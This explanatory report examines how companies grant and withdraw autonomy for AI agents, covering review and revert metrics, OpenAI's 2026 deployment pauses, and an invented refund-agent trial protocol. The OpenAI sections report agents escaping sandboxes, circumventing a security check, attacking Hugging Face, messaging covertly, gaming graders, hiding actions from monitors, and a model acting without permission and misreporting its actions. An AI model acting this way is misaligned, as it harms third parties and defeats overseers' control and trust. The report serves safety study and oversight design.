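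The company began approving some changes automatically late in the period, but much of the drop in review seems to have happened because reviewers ran out of time. Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in 224 organisations, the review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' changes would seem to need more.

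### Whether reverts are a sufficient guardrail

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, so a rise in reverts would suggest that more bad code was getting through. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, while the share that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out other losses of quality.

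Reverts alone are too weak a guardrail for giving an agent more autonomy. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. The study also measures how many pull requests are themselves reverts, which doesn't show whether AI-written changes are undone more often than others. And since the company set no non-inferiority margin, an unchanged revert rate could pass Spotify's deterioration test without showing that the harm is acceptably small.

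At April 2026 levels of AI use, the average developer's reverts had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests had risen to 1.8 times theirs. The revert rate therefore fell even though there were more reverts. A coding agent's guardrails should include failures per month as well as failures per change, because additional harmless changes lower the failure rate without reducing the number of failures that affect customers.

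Bug fixes per developer rose even faster, 2.6-fold. This could mean that developers finally had time to fix old bugs, or that they were fixing new ones. To find out, the researchers checked whether the author of an AI-written change opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within 7 or 14 days. Fixes were more common after AI-written changes, but so were new features, by nearly the same amount. The check is coarse because a fix followed about 45% of all changes within a week, and it didn't establish that the fix repaired the earlier change.

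Two weeks is also too short to detect harms that take time to appear. A security fault may do no damage until an attacker finds it, and hard-to-maintain code causes problems only when someone needs to change it. The whole study was short for this purpose, because the company's use of AI-written code rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026. If half of all security faults are found within a year of merging, and half of the rest in the following year, then only about 15% of the faults merged at a steady rate over the last six months of the study would have been found by its end.

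Other research that He and colleagues cite disagrees about long-term effects. Some studies find more complex code and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder), while one controlled experiment found that other developers had no extra difficulty when they later changed code written with AI. The harm is therefore uncertain, and a flat revert rate doesn't rule it out. Before letting an agent merge its own code, a company could have security specialists examine a random sample of merged changes and count service failures for several months. It could also ask developers who didn't work on the code to modify some of it, and measure how long they take.

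### More code than finished software

A company weighing these risks against the gains also has to decide what counts as a gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

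After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished software. The number of new apps generally rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI doesn't speed up as much, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means the two are poor substitutes. At zero, extra code would be useless without proportionally more human work. The study isn't randomised, relies mainly on public projects and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The gap may also arise because the extra code is less valuable.

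Releases are a better success metric for a gate than commits because they are closer to what the company wants. The choice also affects the guardrails. If commits rise 180% and releases 30%, each release contains about 2.2 times as many commits as before, so the number of faults in each release could more than double even if the agent's fault rate per commit stays the same.

If review limits how often a company can release software, removing it would seem an easy way to release more. That could be worthwhile for changes where review rarely finds problems, but the company should first record what reviewers catch to identify those changes.

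### GitLab's advice on thresholds

GitLab, which sells software for building and releasing programs, advises companies to set an explicit accuracy or success rate that an agent must meet over enough cases before it gets more autonomy. It suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output, how often the agent hands work back, and how much it finishes without help. This is company guidance rather than research, and it doesn't specify a threshold or sample size.

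Acceptance rate is a dangerous measure when reviewers are tired. Suppose an agent passes a trial if reviewers accept at least 95% of its next 200 actions, and each action has a 10% chance of being wrong. If reviewers reject every wrong action and accept the rest, the agent has a 0.8% chance of passing. If they catch only 13.6% of the wrong actions, as the testers did with dangerous commands, its chance of passing is more than 99.9%.

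GitLab warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none. But it also recommends that companies regularly ask why an agent that has met the threshold for more autonomy hasn't been given it. That puts pressure on anyone who wants to wait for evidence that takes longer to appear, such as security faults. A company could avoid this by making a follow-up period part of the threshold, so that an agent can't meet it until the period is over.

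## OpenAI's paused and restored deployments in 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and its staff use some of its models before customers do. In 2026 it repeatedly gave its models more access, withdrew that access when something went wrong, and restored some of it.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a long-running model | Before July | Limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
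| Cybersecurity tests | Around 5 July, after a server failure | Tests restarted by 8 July |
| Some training of models meant for release | After the July attack on Hugging Face | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Summer | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | About 20 September | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
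| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Still held back in mid-November |

### A long-running model inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI began with limited, monitored use inside the company.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public instructions for the task asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and deliberately worked around a security check that had stopped it.

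OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. The disclosure did little damage, but OpenAI couldn't undo it, even though the model was only used internally.

After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and to remember instructions during long tasks.
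3. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access based on this evidence.

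OpenAI did not say how many replays it ran, and it published no catch rate, evaluation window or pass mark. If the replays produced 20 bad actions and the safeguards caught 18, for example, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%. The model also didn't always repeat its bad behaviour in a replay, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards.

The severity grades are open to question too. In one missed action, the model ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Both did little harm partly because they failed, so a gate should grade an action by what it would have done if it had worked.

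OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned. Its account doesn't include the number of sessions. If there were 300 independent sessions, the upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention would be about 1%, and if there were 3,000, it would be about 0.1%.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that account, OpenAI linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside sandboxes when they found ways to reach the internet and message each other. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of this activity.

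OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but those monitors didn't run on this test, so the clean weeks it had just reported covered only part of its agents' activity.

In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down a shared server. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the tests restarted. The leaders who handled the failure didn't know that agents had been using the server to communicate. By 8 July the agents had new ways to communicate and were back on the internet, but an alert exposed them only on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.

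That restart was probably the worst decision of the year, because OpenAI repaired the visible fault before it understood what the agents had been doing. A restart rule could require a written explanation of the failure and a check with every team that had reported odd behavior by the same agents.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A trial with only solvable tasks would probably have missed the behaviour, so a gate for a persistent agent should include impossible tasks and count stopping safely as a success.

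The test also ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight and a known incident is easier to catch than a new one.

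Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out the May sightings and most of the following week, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outside investigators should be able to choose their own window.

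### The August pause and restart

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

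OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat behaviour that scores well, for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI used the time to attack and strengthen its research systems and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend.

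OpenAI restored its deployments in stages. It checked each type of work separately and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. *The Digital Apprentice* similarly uses a separate count for each skill, but OpenAI's conditions mostly concern the environment rather than the agent's record.

The August account also sets out a useful demotion rule. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

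OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but gives no results from the smaller runs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much evidence of alignment OpenAI had gathered, or how much it would have considered enough.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

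This was much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. But staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop the run. The alert may not have had the highest priority, in which case the 30-minute rule didn't strictly apply. Even so, automatic pausing would be safer for an agent that can do a lot in two hours.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It had teams of agents attack its restricted research environments, and some agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. After fixing the flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, it resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

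OpenAI said it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, the kind the July agents used. The repaired system needs its own test, as a driverless fleet does when it returns after a suspension. A suitable condition would be that no escape goes undetected in a new round of attacks, with the number of attacks set in advance.

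Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had also been searching its records since July and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A count based on complaints would have missed many of those cases.

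### GPT-6 Astra in stages, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

OpenAI concluded by September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and chose to release it with different permissions for different users. A small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get a more restricted version.

A monitor would also watch customers' tasks. If it flagged a possibly unauthorised action, users of ChatGPT or Codex might have to review the action before the task continued, while a task running through a company's own software would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted that risk in return for a stronger safeguard. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of testers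 or the results required before the next group gets access.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but did not give it even a limited public release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model sometimes acted without permission or gave a false account of its actions. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post that quotes the original *Wall Street Journal* interview, adds that both problems were regressions from GPT-6 Astra.

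The new model was less "lazy" when a task got hard, but OpenAI let a guardrail override this success metric, as a gate should. A single weighted score might have let the extra persistence offset the overstepping. The two may well have the same cause, since a model that keeps trying at a hard task is also more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

OpenAI hasn't published how far below the bar the model fell. If the bar depends on the comparison with the previous model, performance could also decline gradually. For example, if each new version may overstep in one percentage point more of its tasks than the last, the rate could rise five points over five versions without any version failing. A fixed upper limit on the rate prevents this.

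OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. The result would need new tests, because the training could change the behaviour that failed.

### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Every stage described so far relies on an agent's record to predict what it will do with more autonomy. That prediction may fail for very capable models, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or the test may differ from real use in ways that matter.

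Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it oversteps in only 1% of tests. It then has an 89% chance of passing the earlier gate, which allows six failures in 400 cases. A model that overstepped in 5% of tests would almost never pass. Running 4,000 tests wouldn't help, because it would only measure the misleading 1% more precisely.

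OpenAI found that the July agents often discussed how the grader would score them, which it calls metagaming. Most already had the answer the test asked for, but some had read the published description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they found the answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make.

In this case, thinking about the test made the agents behave worse. A model that acts to raise its score could behave better or worse when it suspects a test, so the usual worry that models behave better covers only one possibility. The incident doesn't show how often models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes when they do.

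The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI also advised against showing automated graders a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from the people who read that reasoning.

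A gate could use the model's reasoning to report failure rates separately for tests the model appeared to recognise and tests it didn't. A large difference would make the overall pass rate untrustworthy. A small difference would offer only limited reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

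Results can also depend heavily on the test setting, and someone who sees only one test could easily misjudge which model is safer to trust. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests that tempt a model to attack nearby systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, according to Mint.

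*Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of honeypot tests either. If Astra made no attempts in 50 independent tests, the upper limit on its attempt rate would be 5.8%. With 500 tests, it would be 0.6%. Neither limit would apply to the Institute's setting.

### What limited exposure can and can't fix

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will ever match real use, so a company should release a model to a few people, watch it closely and be ready to stop. The long-running model supports this argument, because existing tests missed its bad behaviour and limited internal use revealed it before wider release.

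A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will still face real tasks at the limited stage. But it may also know that it is being monitored, and behave differently once the monitoring ends. A company should therefore keep some monitoring permanently, even after an agent has built a good record. OpenAI runs its monitor on Astra while customers use it, which is a sensible use of the extra computing.

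Trials also have to limit what agents can reach, not only who can use them. The July test had no customers, yet it harmed another company because the agents could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) draws this lesson. During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. As staff and then customers get access, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. A safety review has to approve each expansion of access.

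Some of these decisions now involve a safety case, like the one California requires from driverless car companies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries and tie each case to a given context. A safety case for resuming training might claim that the agent can't reach the internet, that the monitor would detect it within 15 minutes if it did, and that staff would stop it within another 30. The September incident would have contradicted the claims about internet access and staff response but supported the one about detection. An incident shows which part of the argument needs new evidence, and evidence from an earlier model or sandbox is removed when it no longer applies.

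The credibility of a safety case still depends on who judges it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company plans to revise, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This gives the final say to people who also bear the commercial cost of a delay. OpenAI's September guidance, which covered only reinforcement learning, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Safety cases will be more convincing when outsiders can check them against thresholds set in advance, and when METR and Redwood can verify repairs as well as find faults.

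### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's rivals had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta reported models escaping sandboxes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Without the number of runs for each model, this count doesn't show which model was more likely to misbehave.

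In August, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web reports that Anthropic based this argument on a 186-page risk report. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was narrower than OpenAI's September pause. Pausing only the risky environments interrupts less training, but it works only if the company knows which environments are risky, and in July OpenAI's monitors were missing from the test that caused the damage.

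Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This kind of delay has an advantage over OpenAI's pauses in July and September because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a failure first.

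On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules. It suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If a threshold relied mainly on this measure, a much more capable agent could therefore pass without a new review.

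## A complete protocol worked through for a refund agent

The refund agent, shop and results in this section are invented. The shop sells household goods online and gets 200 refund requests a day for orders of $50 or less. Staff decide all of them, and the shop would like an agent to do most of this work. Staff handle every request above $50 throughout the trial, so the figures exclude those.

### What the shop writes down first

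*E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, says a company should describe its main analysis in the protocol before a trial starts. Only planned analyses can confirm that a drug works. The shop applies the same rule to its agent.

The protocol first defines the agent's context. The agent runs on one version of one model and has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund and reply to the customer. It handles returned, faulty and missing items for account holders who write in English. Staff still handle gift cards, disputed card payments and anything the policy leaves to their discretion.

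The payment tool enforces the money limits. It pays at most $6,000 a day in total and at most $50 per order, so nobody can split a $200 claim into four $50 refunds. It sends money only to the card used for the order.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends freezing a new version of an agent and recording a digital fingerprint of it before anyone draws the test cases. It also recommends recording model settings, tool versions, timeouts and retry rules. Retry rules matter a lot for a refund agent, which might pay twice if it retries a payment after a timeout.

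The agent also sees three similar past decisions with each request, and the shop freezes the collection they come from too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tests this design by switching the recorded outcomes of the same three cases from "deny" to "approve" and measuring how the approval rate changes. One test request came from a customer who had played a game for three hours before an update removed its advertised co-op mode. Without any past cases, the same model approved this request on some attempts and denied it on others. Adding cases to the collection could therefore change the agent's decisions even if nobody changes the model.

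The unit is one request, but if a customer makes several during the window, they count together as one case. That case fails if the agent makes a serious error on any of them.

The success metric is the median time from request to decision, which must be at least 20% shorter than when staff decide. The shop rejected customer satisfaction as a metric because an agent can raise it by giving money away. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a service agent whose memory showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time. When a customer asked only about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund.

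### Which mistakes count as serious

*trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight duties for an online retailer's refund agent. They include verifying the customer, confirming eligibility before any money moves, refunding exactly the authorised amount and passing ineligible customers to a person. The shop uses these duties to define its three guardrails:

- A wrongful payment sends money to someone who isn't entitled to it, or is wrong by more than $5.
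- A wrongful refusal denies a refund that the policy guarantees.
- An out-of-scope action is anything missing from the written list of permitted actions, even if it does no damage.

Wrongful payments and wrongful refusals are the serious errors, and the upper 95% limit on their combined rate must be below 0.5%. The shop allows no out-of-scope actions. It records smaller faults, such as a reply that promises the money a day too early, but they don't affect the gate.

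This combined limit is weak against fraud. If 10% of customers aren't entitled to a refund, 5,000 cases include about 500 of them. Wrongly paying ten of those would give an error rate of 0.2% overall, but 2% among the people the agent should have turned down. The shop accepts this because each mistake costs at most $50. A shop with more fraud should set a separate limit for ineligible requests.

The agent may also ask the customer for a missing document or pass the request to staff. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a similar option in a system that judges sellers' appeals on a large e-commerce platform. When the evidence is insufficient, the system lists the checks that nobody has done yet. An agent that passed every request to staff would never make a serious error, so the shop leaves requests passed to staff out of the error count. It still includes them in the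 handling time to measure the delay.

Du and colleagues found that senior reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had done an extra check, such as looking up a supplier, rather than because they reasoned better from the same file. The shop's reviewers therefore open the carrier's tracking page and the payment record instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

Reviewers can still get a verdict wrong. *CARE* (2026) describes two customer-service conversations in which the agent showed an order from the wrong merchant. In one, this was first judged a failure, but a second review found that the agent was only suggesting an order for the customer to confirm. In the other, the agent checked the wrong order even though the customer had named the right merchant. The shop has two people judge each suspected serious error separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

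### The four stages

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Window | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Decides each request but can't pay or reply | Decide every request without seeing the agent's answer | 28 days | Serious errors below the limit; no attempt to act out of scope |
| 2. Prior review | Proposes a decision and a reply | Approve or correct each one before it takes effect | 28 days, then 30 for disputes | The same, counting errors that staff corrected |
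| 3. Retrospective review | Pays or refuses by itself, up to $50 | Review every case by the next working day | 28 days, then 30 for disputes | The same, and at least 20% faster |
| 4. Sampled review | As in stage 3 | Review a random 5% | No end date | None |

Before stage 1, the agent has to pass a test on old requests that caused trouble. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying known failures in this way before shadow running.

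During shadow running, the shop examines the requests on which the agent and staff disagree, plus a random 200 on which they agree, to catch errors they both make. In stage 2, the shop plants errors in 30 proposals, and if staff catch fewer than 27, the window doesn't count.

The same $50 limit applies from the first day, so the evidence from each stage covers the refunds the agent will later make alone.

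These gates need far more cases than some published ones. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes promoting software-release agents after 30 decisions, then 50 actions, then 100 deployments. The last step requires a 95% success rate and no policy violations. An agent that breaks policy in 1% of deployments would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation.

### Three days of cases and two months of waiting

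With no serious errors, the upper limit falls below 0.5% after 598 cases. With one error it takes about 950 cases, and with two about 1,260. At 200 requests a day, 598 cases arrive in three days.

As with the email agent, a few days are too short to cover the usual variation in the work, and the shop's customers have 30 days to dispute a decision. The shop therefore sets a minimum of four weeks and waits 30 days after the last case before it decides whether the agent has passed the gate. The agent keeps working at the same stage during the wait. Cases from this period don't count toward the gate, but a bad enough error can still stop the trial.

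The shop receives 5,600 requests in four weeks. Suppose 5,000 cases remain after it excludes requests the agent passed to staff and combines the remaining requests from the same customer. Then the upper limit on the serious error rate stays below 0.5% if there are at most 16 serious errors.

The longer window, which allows 16 errors, is better than the shorter one, which allows none. It stops slightly more agents whose true error rate is at the limit and far fewer good ones.

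| True rate of serious errors | Passes with none in 598 | Passes with at most one in 950 | Passes with at most 16 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 43% | 97% |
| 0.3% | 17% | 22% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The full trial takes 28 days in shadow and 58 in each of the next two stages. This adds up to 144 days, or a little under five months, if the agent passes every gate at the first attempt.

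### The same protocol with ten requests a day

A smaller shop with ten requests a day gets 280 cases in four weeks. Even if none of them contains a serious error, the upper limit on the serious-error rate is 1.1%, more than twice what the gate allows. The shop needs 60 days to collect 598 cases and 95 days to collect 950, so the required sample size determines the length of the window.

The smaller shop has to choose between these two plans before it starts. Under the shorter plan, an agent with an excellent true error rate of 0.1% would pass all three gates in a row only 17% of the time. The longer plan, with 950 cases and one error allowed, raises that to 43% but takes 345 days. The supplier may well replace the model during that time, which would restart the count.

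Some live trials are this small. The appeals system that Du and colleagues built handled 136 cases in about four weeks of live use, and none of its 48 approvals wrongly reinstated a seller. They report this as 100% precision, but with only 48 approvals, the true rate of wrongful approvals could be as high as 6%.

The small shop could shorten the trial by running the shadow stage on last year's 3,650 requests, provided it hides the recorded decisions from the agent. That would save about three months. The shop could also lower the largest refund to $25, which halves the worst loss from each mistake and could justify a limit of 1%. It would then need 474 cases with one error allowed, which would take 48 days.

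Staying at prior review is probably the best choice. If each decision takes five minutes, ten requests a day take staff 50 minutes, and an agent that drafts the decisions already saves part of that. Saving the rest isn't worth a year of trials.

### Three results at the third gate

Suppose the larger shop's agent reaches the end of stage 3, the first stage in which it pays by itself.

The agent makes decisions 35% faster. After the dispute period, 5,000 cases contain six serious errors and no out-of-scope actions. The upper confidence limit on the serious error rate is 0.24%, so the agent moves to sampled review.

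**The agent is 40% faster but fails a guardrail.** The count of serious errors on day 28 is 14, which would have been a pass. Over the next 30 days, disputes reveal nine more. In each case the carrier had logged a returned parcel late, and both the agent and the reviewers had believed that the customer never sent it. With 23 errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.65%, which fails the guardrail, so the agent goes back to prior review.

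The nine refusals stay in the count because the protocol defines a wrongful refusal by what the policy guaranteed the customer. The head of customer service will object, correctly, that they were the carrier's fault and have a single cause, but neither point changes what the policy guaranteed. She may also point out that 23 mistakes of up to $50 cost at most $1,150, much less than the staff time saved. But customers pay for the wrongful refusals, while the shop keeps the saving. If she thinks 0.5% is too strict, she can propose a different limit for the next trial. The agent also needs a new rule for parcels with no tracking record, such as passing those requests to staff.

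Suppose decisions are 35% faster and nobody has found a serious error, but the reviewers fell behind and have read only 400 of the original 5,000 cases. The upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.75%, so the agent stays at stage 3. The reviewers read the remaining cases, and the shop then decides whether the agent passes the gate. Spotify's non-inferiority tests follow the same rule that a trial with too little data can't pass, and the FDA takes the same view of drug trials.

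### What ten reviews a day miss

Reviewing every request at two minutes each takes almost seven hours a day. In stage 4, staff review 5% of requests, or ten a day, which takes 20 minutes.

Suppose the rate of serious errors rises to 1%. The agent then makes two serious errors a day, and each review has a one in 100 chance of finding one. At ten reviews a day, staff find the first after ten days on average, when the agent has made about 20. There is a 37% chance that they find none in those ten days. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need 30 days, during which the agent makes about 60.

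All of this assumes reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the average delay doubles to 20 days. Using a language model as the reviewer could lengthen the delay further. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an automated judge on an agent that takes restaurant orders. In one batch, the judge found two of the nine kinds of problem that people had found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. If a judge caught 22% of individual errors, the first detection would take 45 days on average.

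Customers will report some wrongful refusals, but hardly any will report a refund they weren't owed. The shop should therefore use most of its ten reviews to check refunds the agent paid, and calculate the error rates for payments and refusals separately.

An agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.2% will still have one error in the sample every 50 days on average, so a single error doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. When staff find one, they go back to reviewing every case for the next five days, or about 1,000 requests. If they find six or more serious errors in that time, the agent returns to prior review. This rule would catch an agent with a 1% error rate 93% of the time and wrongly demote one with a 0.2% rate about 2% of the time.

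For the shop with ten requests a day, a 5% sample means one review every two days, and reviewers would find the first error after 200 days on average. If that shop ever reached stage 3, it should keep reviewing every case.

### Who decides

Drug trials often have a data monitoring committee, which examines the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how to set one up. It was still a draft in July 2026, according to the FDA website, and will eventually replace FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

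Under the draft, committee members should have no financial interest in the outcome and no other role in the trial. People with known strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The committee works under a written charter that sets when it meets, what data it sees and what it can recommend.

The shop appoints a committee made up of a fraud analyst, the person in charge of complaints and a statistician from outside the company. None of them worked on the agent. CTTI (2025), a body that publishes recommendations on running clinical trials, distinguishes external committees from those inside the sponsor's organisation. The shop's committee is a mixture. Two members are employees of the company, which would profit from promoting the agent, so the statistician must agree before the agent can be promoted.

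In medicine, the committee only recommends, and the company running the trial decides. But the company still needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug, whereas nobody outside the shop has to approve its refund agent. The shop therefore makes the committee's rejections binding. The head of customer service can hold back an agent the committee would promote, but can't promote one it has rejected.

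Someone else has to classify the errors. The FDA recommends that the people who judge individual outcomes not know which treatment the patient received, and that the monitoring committee leave those judgments to them. The shop can hide whether the agent or staff made each decision by mixing some old staff decisions, unlabeled, into the review pile. This also shows how often staff make serious errors, which many companies have never measured.

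The FDA wants the committee to see benefits as well as harms, because patients may reasonably accept side effects from a drug that saves lives. This argument is weaker for refunds, because a faster answer does not help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. The shop's committee therefore counts the errors before it sees the handling times.

The team that built the agent doesn't see the running total of errors. The FDA warns that knowing interim results can change how staff run a trial. Builders who knew the agent had made 15 errors with a week to go might start sending hard requests to staff. They still hear about any fault that needs urgent repair, but a repair changes the agent and so restarts the evaluation window.

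### Stopping, demotion and restarts

FDA advises that it should usually take less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it early for benefit. The shop never promotes an agent early. Anyone on the refund team can stop it at once, and must do so after:

- any out-of-scope action, including a payment above $50 or to a different card
- a second payment for the same refund
- disclosure of another customer's data
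- a payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log.

The last trigger requires someone to compare the two sets of records every day. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends this kind of check because an agent's log can be incomplete. The paper also recommends naming, before a pilot begins, a person responsible for undoing the rollout. In the shop this is the duty manager, who practises using the off-switch before stage 3.
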